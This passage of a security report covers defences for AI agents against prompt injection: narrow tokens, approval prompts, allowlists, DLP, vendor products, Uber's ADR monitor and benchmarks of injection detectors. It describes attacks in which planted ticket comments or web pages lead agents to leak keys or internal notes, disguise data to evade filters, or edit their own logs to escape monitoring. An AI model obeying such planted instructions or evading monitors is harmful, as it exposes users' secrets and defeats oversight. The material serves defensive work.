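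The attacker can still target whatever the agent needs for its work. Suppose the ticket server has tools for both reading tickets and posting replies. The attacker could write a new comment instructing the agent to search other customers' tickets for passwords and post them in a reply.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Companies rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test software), which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. In a vendor's analysis, accounts across several clouds used 1% of their permissions. Neither figure measures agents, but agents inherit permissions like these, and a hijacked agent can take minutes to try all the permissions a person may never use.

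Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) limits where a token can be used. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it, and it must not pass a token it receives on to another service. A token stolen from the ticket server therefore shouldn't work on the mail server. The specification also recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

Token lifetime matters because identity systems don't check every action. Microsoft evaluates Conditional Access when it issues or refreshes a token, although some services support faster enforcement for specific events. Without faster enforcement, an agent with an hour-long token issued at 10:00 could keep working until 11:00 even if an administrator blocked it at 10:05. With five-minute tokens, it would lose access by 10:10. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that revocation has to interrupt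 tasks already under way, and that agents started by another agent may keep running after someone stops the first.

Keeping an agent's tokens narrow is harder during long tasks, because the agent may need more access as it learns more. The July 2026 version of MCP allows for this with step-up authorisation, in which the agent requests additional scopes partway through a task. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the agent's software should keep the earlier scopes when requesting new ones. Permissions can therefore accumulate during a session, which is a good reason to end the session when the task ends.

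*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) measured the effect of narrowing access tokens in a simulation with 8,100 possible actions. When every agent received the same broad token, a compromised sub-agent could perform all of them. When a broker issued a narrower token at each handover, the average fell to 1.5 actions. That result follows almost directly from the design, since the broker allowed only the delegated actions. The authors also work for a company that sells this kind of control. The measure counts the actions available to an attacker but ignores how harmful they are, and a single action may be enough to cause serious harm.

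For the ticket agent, the company could issue a token that covers only this customer's tickets and expires after ten minutes. If the agent also had to fetch logs from a server, it could receive a login certificate with a similar lifetime instead of the engineer's permanent key. A stolen copy of either would soon stop working. The token blocks access to other customers' tickets, but this ticket may contain internal notes that the customer should not see. If the comment includes an instruction to post those notes, the token does not prevent the agent from following it.

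### Asking a person to approve

Approval prompts let a person approve or refuse a consequential action before the agent takes it. The engineer, having asked only for a summary, could refuse a request to post a reply. But evidence from real use and experiments suggests that people often approve such requests anyway.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Its test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, the testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline one would expect from fatigue. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). However, Anthropic was making the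 case for its own feature, and a block rate doesn't show how much legitimate work the classifier would stop.

Users describe the same habit in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), where 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what the command would do.

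Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. Planted instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The screens produced these results:

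| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

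Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from combining them was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a 20-minute session where half the requests were attacks. An engineer who sees one attack in a year of prompts would probably do worse.

Asking people to set rules in advance did not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions, while those who first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" blocked about 40%. The second group chose "ask" for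 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the time of the action, and they approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

Approval prompts should therefore be rare. The ticket agent could read without approval but would need it to send any message outside the company. The approval screen should show the full text, the recipient and the engineer's original request. An attack like the one in the invoice case would still be possible. The agent could put the internal notes in a file called "diagnostics", then ask to attach it to a reply that the engineer does want to send.

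### Restricting where data can go

A network allowlist lists the destinations a program may contact and blocks all others. The ticket agent needs only two destinations, its model provider and the ticket system. With this allowlist in place, the original upload to the attacker's web address fails, even if the engineer approves it and nobody has reported the address as malicious.

The company has to enforce the list outside the agent, because a hijacked agent could change its own settings. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending all of an agent's traffic through a separate program, called a sidecar, that allows, edits or refuses each message. The agent starts with no network access and receives permission for a particular destination, type of data and purpose. The paper offers this as a reference design and reports no test of it,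 but a company can enforce the limits on destinations with an ordinary firewall or proxy.

As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, a destination rule cannot stop an agent from sending too much to an approved recipient. For example, the ticket system is an approved recipient, and the customer reads the replies sent through it. The problem is bigger for coding agents, which often need sites where anyone can open an account. An attacker's project on GitHub has the same domain as the company's own.

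DLP can inspect what the agent sends to these approved destinations. A private key is easy to recognise because the file normally begins with a standard line identifying it. A DLP rule that matches this line would block a reply containing the key, provided the tool can read the text. Agents encrypt their connections, so the tool has to inspect the data on the laptop before encryption or at a proxy that decrypts it. Some newer products do this through hooks in the agent itself.

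A comment can also include instructions to disguise the data. If the agent encodes the key in another alphabet or spreads it over several replies, the standard line no longer appears, so a simple pattern doesn't match. The company can block encoded text as well, but this also stops some legitimate attachments.

Internal notes are harder to protect because they have no standard format. Suppose a note says that the customer's outage came from a flaw the company has not yet fixed. Some DLP tools would recognise an exact copy, but the agent can paraphrase the note in plain English and send it through an approved tool to the customer who opened the ticket.

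### Can permissions express the purpose of a task?

NIST argues in *Back to the Future* that many of the problems with agents are old ones: shared credentials, permanent keys, broad access and too many approval prompts. It advises building on existing standards, which already provide narrow, short-lived tokens restricted to one service. One newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token describe a specific transaction instead of a general scope.

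The ticket example partly supports this view. A container without the key folder stops the original theft, as does a two-entry allowlist, and neither requires software that understands what the engineer wanted. Fixed rules can also control the details of an action when someone knows the acceptable values in advance. Mellafe Zuvic built a filter that allows payouts only to accounts on the operator's list, up to a set amount. It refused all 48 prepared attacks, and then all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could see the reasons for earlier refusals. The prepared attacks had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a "not a number" value as an amount, so even a simple rule needs testing.

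Surapani and colleagues argue that static permissions do not describe the task. A scope such as `files.read` leaves out the purpose, the permitted recipients, the relevant documents and when the task is complete. They find the same gap in the access systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can restrict the kinds of tools an agent may use but cannot establish which user request justifies a particular call. In Mellafe Zuvic's payout example, static permissions would allow a small payment to a listed account even if the company owed the recipient nothing.

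Tighter configuration can only partly solve this problem, because the administrator has to know beforehand what the agent will need. Companies use agents partly because the model works that out during the task. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST is still collecting comments on the project.

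Researchers have started to include a task's purpose in the agent's permissions. *DelegateGuard* (2026) converts the user's authorisation into a grant that covers the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations and the destinations. An agent that delegates part of the task can narrow but not widen this grant. For the ticket, the grant might allow internal notes to go only to the engineer, which would rule out the reply. But this requires translating the engineer's sentence into a grant. Surapani and colleagues warn that such translations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended.

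Hossain and colleagues instead tested a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of unsafe effects carried out by one agent from 43.3% to 5.0%. Its policies included explicit restrictions such as "summary totals only", which people do not usually write when they ask for a summary.

A company can partly solve this problem with its existing tools by setting up a separate agent profile for each kind of task. The engineer asked for a summary, and a profile for summaries needs no reply tool, shell or web access. With that profile, the customer's comment can still distort the summary, but the agent has no way to send the notes to the customer. The company then has more profiles to maintain, and staff will be tempted to use the broadest one for everything. An agent that answers customers needs the reply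 tool, so it could still disclose internal notes.

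## Products extended or built for agents

Permissions cannot stop an agent from paraphrasing internal notes in a permitted reply, so a product has to inspect the reply's content, preferably alongside the engineer's request. Vendors have extended their security products to do this, and Uber has built its own system. Where a product intervenes largely determines what it can inspect and whether it can act in time.

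### Where a product can intervene

An endpoint sensor is a program that runs on the same computer as the agent. EDR relies on one, and some newer sensors also collect the session history that agents save on disk. A gateway is a server between agents and the models or tools they call. Hooks let other software inspect an agent's steps and can make the agent wait for approval. A text-classifying guardrail is a model that scores text for signs of an attack. It needs a gateway or a hook to supply the text and act on the score.

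| | What it can inspect | Can it block in time? | Delay | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint sensor | Processes, files and connections, plus saved sessions in some products | Yes for a suspicious process, no if it collects sessions afterwards | Hardly any | High if it uploads sessions, which include prompts and source code |
| Gateway | Messages that pass through it | Yes | An extra stop for every message | High, because one server handles everyone's conversations |
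| Hook | Prompts, planned tool calls and tool results, in supported agents | Yes | The agent waits for each check | Depends on whether the check runs on the laptop or at a vendor |
| Classifier | Only the text it receives | Only through a gateway or hook | Milliseconds for a small model, seconds for a large one | Depends on where the model runs |

In the support-ticket theft, a hook that runs after the ticket tool responds could pass the customer's comment to a classifier before the model receives it. If the classifier doesn't flag the comment, a hook before the next tool call could still block the command that prints the key. An endpoint sensor could terminate the shell, but it would have to do so without access to the comment or the engineer's request. A gateway that handles only MCP traffic would receive the comment but miss the theft, because the agent reads and uploads the key with its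 built-in shell.

Li and colleagues considered a gateway for Uber but chose a sensor instead. They write that a gateway is easier to build but requires changes to the agent programs, doesn't work with streamed answers, and lacks context such as which packages the user has installed. In a guide to Microsoft's protection for centrally managed agents, Trent warns of another weakness, which is that the protection covers only agents that connect to their tools through Microsoft's own MCP service.

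Delay limits how thorough a check can be. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the developers of a small guard model report a median of 14.3 milliseconds per check. Uber's system, which reasons about a whole session, takes 18.5 seconds on average. If an agent made 28 tool calls, the small model would add less than half a second, while an 18.5-second check before every call would add almost nine minutes. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says a check that adds seconds to every call is unusable in interactive agents. It also warns that false positives break an agent's work silently, so operators may not notice them.

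A security product may analyse only part of the data it receives about an agent. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, can ask an outside security system to approve each tool call. Microsoft says Defender receives the call's parameters and the results of earlier steps. CrowdStrike's product uses the same kind of connection, but CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that the product analyses only the tool's name and inputs. Copilot Studio also sends it the user's prompt and recent conversation, so the customer shares that text without gaining any protection from it.

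If the support agent ran in Copilot Studio, CrowdStrike's check could find a private key in a reply, but it would not examine the customer's comment or compare the reply with the engineer's request. If an administrator sets a rule to redact the key, the product only reports it and lets the whole reply go out, including the key.

Copilot Studio waits one second for an answer. If none arrives, it applies the error behaviour the company has configured, according to Pangea's version of the same documentation. A security team should find out whether that setting allows or blocks the call.

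### What Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have added

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint uses hooks to check for prompt injection in the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a page of a project's documentation that contains hidden instructions to read a local settings file and post its contents to an outside address. Defender blocks the attack when the page arrives. In audit mode, Defender raises an alert but lets the agent continue.

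Microsoft's documentation lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. A newer walkthrough by Appel adds the GitHub Copilot app, Claude Desktop's code mode and two extensions for a code editor. For a few agents without hooks, including ChatGPT Desktop, Defender can instead inspect the network traffic between the agent and its model. That doesn't work if the agent uses HTTP/3 (a newer web protocol) or certificate pinning, which makes a program accept only its provider's certificates.

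The feature is still in preview and needs test versions of Defender's software, so Appel advises against using it on more than a couple of test devices. Independent analyst Miller (2026) calls the protected agents a "narrow but important range" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*. Shteinberg says Defender's broader inventory finds more than 20 kinds of agent on Windows and macOS, so a company will probably discover agents that it can't yet protect with this feature. The inventory also shows which agents run with automatic approval, and a team can search for those on the machines of people with access to production systems.

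CrowdStrike calls this product category AI detection and response, or AIDR. Its first AIDR product went on general sale in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Falcon Guardian is the expanded successor to that product. CrowdStrike (2026) says that, for supported agents, Guardian links prompts, tool calls and MCP servers with the processes and files that its endpoint sensor records. A company can also use Guardian to block types of agent it has not approved from running.

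Buyers need to check which functions are available, because the list changes within months. In July 2026, CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) described the link between prompts and processes as "pre-beta". By September the link was part of Guardian, and the gateway was in pre-beta. CrowdStrike's current product page, *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate*, lists the gateway as available, with a "kill switch" that cuts off access to chosen models and providers. It lists several other functions as coming soon, including a kill switch for a particular type of agent and alerts when an agent departs from its usual behaviour.

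These records can also be very expensive to store in a SIEM that charges by volume. CrowdStrike says agents generate "orders of magnitude more telemetry" than people or conventional applications. It sells its own SIEM as the remedy, but its warning is reasonable for anyone who plans to store every tool call.

Palo Alto Networks bought Koi, whose product organises an agent's commands, file access and blocked actions into a timeline for each session. According to Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026), administrators can write their own rules for the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Antigravity. The rules cover shell commands, files, MCP tools, skills and network requests. A rule can block an action, such as opening the folder that stores keys, or make the agent ask the user first.

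Koi also flags employees who sign in to a coding agent with a personal account, by comparing the account's email domain with the company's. Some personal subscriptions let the provider train models on conversations by default, so source code could leave the company without any attack. If a plugin for Claude Code turns out to be dangerous, Koi can delete it and its settings from the laptop.

The three vendors' descriptions include no detection or false positive rates for these functions. Microsoft calls the added delay "minimal" but gives no measurement.

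### How Uber's ADR works

Uber's system is easier to judge because Li and colleagues published its design, code and test results. They call it ADR, for Agentic AI Detection and Response. It works in three steps:

1. **Rebuild the session.** Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save their history in local databases and log files. Once an hour, a sensor reads these files and reconstructs each session: the user's prompt, the model's written reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. It adds the MCP settings and installed packages. A run takes 0.182 seconds on average.
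2. **Triage.** A language model, GPT-4o, screens each session for signs such as injection phrases, requests for credentials, and risky combinations of harmless steps. Its instructions are to pass on anything doubtful and close only clearly harmless sessions.
3. **Investigate.** A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, examines what remains. It can look up a tool's source code, a collection of known attack techniques, and the company's security policies, and it chooses which of these it needs.

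ADR can check a tool's description against its source code. If a ticket server's description mentioned only fetching tickets but its code also collected keys, the investigating model could detect the mismatch, while a filter that read only the conversation could not.

Before deployment, Li and colleagues also used a separate set of agents to create new attacks. One agent varied known attacks, another ran the variants in a sandbox, and a third added the most useful ones to the collection that the investigating model consults. The process favoured variants that got far, looked natural and could do serious damage.

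Because the sensor reads saved files, the agents don't need to be changed. However, a hijacked agent with the user's permissions could in principle edit its own history before the next hourly run. The sensor must also be able to parse each agent's file format, and it can't reconstruct a session from a home-made script that saves nothing.

The records are sensitive, and Uber keeps them for 13 months. Automatic scans remove passwords and similar secrets where possible, and only security staff can access the records. Uber's legal and privacy teams reviewed the system before deployment.

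### The results on two benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested ADR on ADR-Bench, a benchmark they built themselves. Its malicious tasks cover 17 techniques, including indirect prompt injection, tools that become malicious after approval, and actions that break company policy. They compared ADR with Meta's LlamaFirewall and two other published guardrails, GuardAgent and ALRPHFS. GuardAgent uses a language model to check actions against 47 security policies. ALRPHFS compares behaviour with 301 stored attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a larger model.

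They ran the same four systems on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from other researchers, in which the attacks are instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other retrieved content.

| System | ADR-Bench: attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench: benign tasks flagged, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo: benign tasks flagged, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
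| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

LlamaFirewall's results differ most between the two benchmarks. It caught nearly every planted instruction in AgentDojo but flagged more than a third of the harmless tasks. On ADR-Bench, it caught fewer than one in five attacks, probably because many of them involve a malicious tool or misused permissions and contain no suspicious sentence for a text filter to find.

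ADR missed a third of the attacks on ADR-Bench. It caught all nine that tried to bypass security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of five that abused permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but this weakness matters because the internal-notes leak also abuses permissions the agent legitimately holds.

The comparison on ADR-Bench favours ADR because the same people built both. The benchmark's 17 techniques come from the same list that organises ADR's collection of known attacks. Li and colleagues also run ADR on both ADR-Bench and AgentDojo before they change its models or prompts, so AgentDojo is not a fully independent test either.

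This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Li and colleagues removed the collection of known attacks, ADR's recall on ADR-Bench fell from 67% to 59%, still above the best rival's 40%. Removing access to source code instead lowered recall to 57%, and removing the company policies made almost no difference. On AgentDojo, which Li and colleagues did not design, ADR's lead over ALRPHFS was smaller. ADR caught six more attacks, with the same number of false positives. Li and colleagues have released ADR-Bench, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

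Another experiment removed the triage step and sent every session to the investigating model. Recall rose to about 80%, so triage had been dismissing some real attacks despite its cautious instructions. Removing it also led to two false positives, raised costs by 29% and increased the average time per task from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. Li and colleagues kept the triage step because they wanted few false alarms. A company with fewer sessions, or with more to lose from a missed attack, could reasonably choose to remove it.

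### Ten months of use at Uber

Uber ran ADR for more than ten months and extended it to over 7,200 MacBooks. Analysts classed 34% of the alerts they reviewed as true positives. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly authorised tests by Uber's security staff, and 49% were false positives.

ADR had no false positives among the 260 benign tasks of its benchmark, so the production figure is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks in general. Li and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to sessions with a lot of context, such as the analysis of a large codebase. They say many were cautious referrals of complicated work rather than errors as the benchmark defines them, but an analyst still had to read each one. They don't report how many attacks ADR missed in production, which would be very hard to establish.

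Uber also staged an attack much like the support-ticket theft. A malicious email automatically created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When a user's Cursor agent fetched the ticket through an MCP server, the instructions made it read local configuration files and send out the credentials. ADR detected the injection, the credential access and the transfer. In AMTSO's terms this is detection without prevention, because the sensor runs once an hour and can report such a theft only after it has happened.

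ADR found hundreds of credentials that agent sessions had accidentally exposed outside Uber's network. Because of the same delay, a credential had often already left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber had the owners replace the exposed credentials, but there were too many alerts to review by hand.

Uber added hooks to Cursor and Claude Code that scan each prompt before the agent receives it and block the prompt if they find a credential. The hooks look for known credential formats and for unusually random strings, since access keys tend to be random. They don't use a language model. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, they flagged 212 different suspected credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. Li and colleagues don't report recall, so the number of credentials the hooks missed is unknown.

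The hooks are precise because they do a narrow job. Li and colleagues found that simple checks work for credentials with a fixed format but fail when detecting an attack requires understanding the tool or the task. A hook that scans only user prompts would also miss the ticket theft, because the agent reads the key from disk later. Uber's arrangement is still sensible to copy. It blocks automatically where a simple rule is nearly always right and sends an analyst the cases that need judgement.

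### How well guardrails recognise planted instructions

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 prompt-injection detectors that companies can download and run themselves. Liu works at a Japanese research university, and none of the detectors was his own.

The study used AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model and recorded the results, which were harmless by construction. He then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again and labelled every result that had changed as an injection. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to programming questions with attacks inserted.

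Detectors output a score, and the user chooses the threshold for an alert. To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each threshold so that 1% of the harmless texts in a benchmark raised an alert, then counted the attacks caught. The results for six of the detectors were:

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked at the default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
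|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, but it missed almost every attack in AgentDojo at the same false positive rate. At its default threshold, it would also have stopped most of the harmless tasks. It flagged about 30% of the individual tool results, but a task usually produces several, and one false alarm is enough to stop the task. PIGuard gave its highest score to a tool's message that a password had been updated.

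Liu traced PIGuard's success on BIPIA to its training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA texts. The test used different attacks, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool responses. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool responses containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so familiar wording alone did not help.

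Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and its training data. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, the kind of text it has to screen in an agent.

Liu also asked two general-purpose language models whether each tool result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did. Both models were small, so larger ones might do better, but with more delay.

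Even these figures are probably higher than a company would achieve. Liu set the thresholds with the same harmless texts used in the test, and an attacker who tailored attacks to a particular detector would get more of them through. The study also left out commercial services, so its ranking does not apply to Defender, Falcon Guardian or Koi.

LlamaFirewall's poor results in Uber's test may reflect the configuration tested more than the product as a whole. Liu describes Prompt Guard as part of LlamaFirewall, and the current version of Prompt Guard blocked only 2.1% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. Li and colleagues found that LlamaFirewall raised false alarms on 38% of them, but they say their copy used a different Meta model, Llama Guard 3. The two studies also selected and scored tasks differently.

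*WebAgentGuard* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 caught about 2% of attacks against agents that browse the web. The researchers had built a competing guard, so they had an interest in the comparison, but Liu's results also varied widely from one kind of text to another.

A test of a commercial product has similar limits. The consulting firm Milliman built a travel assistant and tested a firewall from DeepKeep, an AI security vendor, on the text that users typed. In Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026), the firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. Milliman does not sell the firewall, but DeepKeep ran the wider attack exercise on the assistant. The paper also does not report how many attacks or legitimate requests the percentages are based on.

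In one of Milliman's own attacks, a hotel owner added a fake official notice to the hotel's database record, saying that competing hotels had lost their licences. When a different user later asked which hotels were available, the assistant repeated the false claim. A filter on user input could not have caught this, because the user's question was harmless.

The false positive results are more useful for predicting how a guardrail will behave in a company. Liu found that detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their performance on ordinary prose predicted this poorly. The format of the text also affects false positives. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's tool results, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, although it still caught only 3% of attacks at the strict threshold.

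A security team can therefore learn a lot about a detector before trying any attacks, by running its agents' ordinary tool results through it and counting the tasks it would have stopped. Defender's audit mode serves the same purpose. Microsoft recommends reviewing the audit alerts on a small group of machines for one to two weeks before wider use, and switching to block mode only once the alerts prove accurate.

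## How vendors market agent security and how to check a claim

A company has to choose which products to trial before it can run one in audit mode, and at that stage it has little information except the vendors' own pages. Vendors repeatedly argue that existing tools are "blind" to agents, that agents need a new category of product, that one platform covers everything, and that a test score proves the protection works. Each argument has some truth in it, so a buyer who dismissed them all as marketing would also make mistakes.

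### "Blind" security tools

Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* makes the first argument most fully. Zenity, which sells security for agents, argues that EDR, IAM and SIEM each record a hijacked agent's actions as a developer's normal work. It concludes that companies need a record of why an agent acted as well as what it did, and that configuring the older tools better won't provide one.

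Much of this is right, as the missing record of the customer's comment in the support-ticket theft showed.

Zenity overstates the rest. It says a web request that steals credentials is identical, at the process level, to one that fetches documentation. But the two commands usually differ in their destination and in the file they name, and EDR often records both details. Zenity also says the threat is visible only when someone looks at the events together, but SIEMs are built to combine events. A container configured without the key folder would also have stopped the theft.

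Zenity reports that 47% of security and IT professionals have experienced an agent security incident, and that these incidents mostly surfaced through existing tools, which is hard to reconcile with the word "blind". The figure can't include undetected incidents, so it doesn't show that the older tools work well. Zenity also reports that most of those affected couldn't reconstruct what had happened. This supports buying agent records to investigate incidents more than it supports buying them to detect incidents.

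Zenity calls the missing record "intent observability". A product can record prompts, tool calls and whatever reasoning the model writes down, but it has to infer intent from that text. Uber's ADR also has to infer intent, and about half of its reviewed alerts were false positives.

The title of Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the text, which says that agentic tools "often operate outside the view of traditional security controls". A buyer can ask the vendor which events these controls miss, then check whether the buyer's own EDR records them.

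### New names for product categories

Palo Alto Networks calls its category "agentic endpoint security". CrowdStrike uses "AI detection and response", and *The Convergence of AI and Data Security*, by the newsletter writer softwareanalyst, describes "Unified Agentic Defense Platforms". Some new names refer to combinations of older functions. SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026), a report from the Black Hat security conference, describes the start-up Ent Security, whose "intent-aware protection" combines elements of EDR, application control, data protection and several other established product types.

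The best argument for a separate category is that agents bring new kinds of software onto a laptop, such as MCP servers, skills and plugins, which older inventories often miss. Palo Alto Networks adds that an agent can carry out an entire attack in minutes, so a company should block risky extensions before anyone installs them. The LiteLLM incident supports the claim about speed, although ordinary EDR reportedly stopped that malware.

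In *Agentic Endpoint Security*, Wermuth accepts that the problem is real but calls the label "a marketing-friendly subset of a much larger problem". A developer who manually installs a malicious code-editor extension exposes the company to much the same danger, with no agent involved. Wermuth connects the spread of the term to Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Koi for about $400 million, and thinks the category serves vendors' consolidation plans better than it serves buyers.

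Wermuth writes for Safety, which sells security for developers' workstations, and a wider definition of the problem matches what Safety sells. The article's checklist also favours the way Safety installs its product, through the software a company uses to manage its computers. Wermuth says this method covers even machines the company has forgotten, but device management reaches only enrolled computers, so it would normally miss a contractor's personal laptop too.

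The criticism is convincing for malicious packages and extensions, which harm a computer no matter who installs them, but weaker for prompt injection, which needs no new software.

### One platform for everything

Palo Alto Networks also describes the endpoint as "the only location capable of providing continuous visibility and control" over all the ways to attack a company's AI. This can't be true of an agent that runs in a provider's cloud. An agent built in Copilot Studio, for example, can read a ticket and reply to it without starting any process on the engineer's laptop.

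A better argument for platforms is that, as softwareanalyst observes, companies' identity, data and detection tools don't communicate in real time, while agents act at machine speed. Joining the records from these tools helps an investigator, as the AgentSight experiment showed on a small scale, and a vendor can join its own products' records more easily than a customer can join those of four vendors. But this doesn't show that each part of the platform is good.

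A platform also has drawbacks for the buyer. According to Wermuth, Palo Alto Networks is building Koi's technology into two of its larger products, so a company that uses another vendor's EDR may have to take on a second platform to get it. Zeltser, a security executive who has published a list of questions for buyers, recommends asking whether a function is useful on its own, whether it is available now or only planned, and whether the company already owns something equivalent. For planned functions, the buyer should get a delivery date and find out what recourse it has if the vendor never ships them.

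### Placing a product in the AI Defense Matrix

*AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026) lets buyers compare products without relying on category names. It is a grid with eight rows for the AI assets a company might defend and six columns for the security functions in a widely used NIST framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A buyer places a product in the grid by asking which asset it defends and which of these functions it performs for that asset.

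Asking first which asset a product protects rules out some products. Zeltser gives the example of a network monitoring product that uses a language model to sort its alerts. It belongs in a traditional category because it protects the network, though its maker may advertise it as "AI security".

Three of the rows matter most for agents. "Runtime AI data" covers prompts, retrieved content and an agent's memory. "AI orchestration tools" covers harnesses, plugins, skills and MCP clients. "AI agent identities" covers agents' accounts, credentials and permissions. Some functions described earlier would fit like this:

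| Function | What it protects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's hourly scan of agent sessions | Runtime AI data | Detect |
| Uber's hooks that block prompts containing credentials | Runtime AI data | Protect |
| Defender's inventory of agents | AI orchestration tools | Identify |
| Koi's removal of a dangerous plugin | AI orchestration tools | Respond |
| Okta's Agent SSO | AI agent identities | Protect |
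| EDR that kills malware an agent has installed | An ordinary computer | Outside the matrix |

The two Uber entries belong to the same programme but do different jobs. A buyer who took "Uber's system protects runtime data" to describe both would expect the hourly scan to stop a theft, which it can't do.

Zeltser and Yu also maintain a catalog that maps 239 products to the grid. They count each pairing of a product with a cell as one coverage claim, and most products have several. Zeltser reports 244 claims for runtime AI data, 212 for orchestration tools, 142 for agent identities and 116 for AI models. Almost half of the products fall in the most crowded cell, protecting runtime data. More than a quarter of the 48 cells are empty.

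Only nine products cover any kind of incident response, and two cover recovery. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) therefore advises companies to assign that work to their own staff and use the recovery tools they already have. A prompt filter, for instance, could not have restored the waiting-list place that the gym-booking assistant deleted.

The catalog also helps buyers check platform claims. About a third of the coverage claims are for areas that a product supports but that are not its main purpose. Other companies have already bought more than one in ten of the products, so buyers should also ask what happens to their contract and data if the vendor is sold.

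An entry in a cell doesn't show how well the product works there. Zeltser and Yu check vendors' claims against public sources, with help from AI, and don't run attacks against the products. The grid may also change, since Zeltser writes that he and Yu aren't certain they grouped the eight asset classes correctly.

### F5's score of 98.36%

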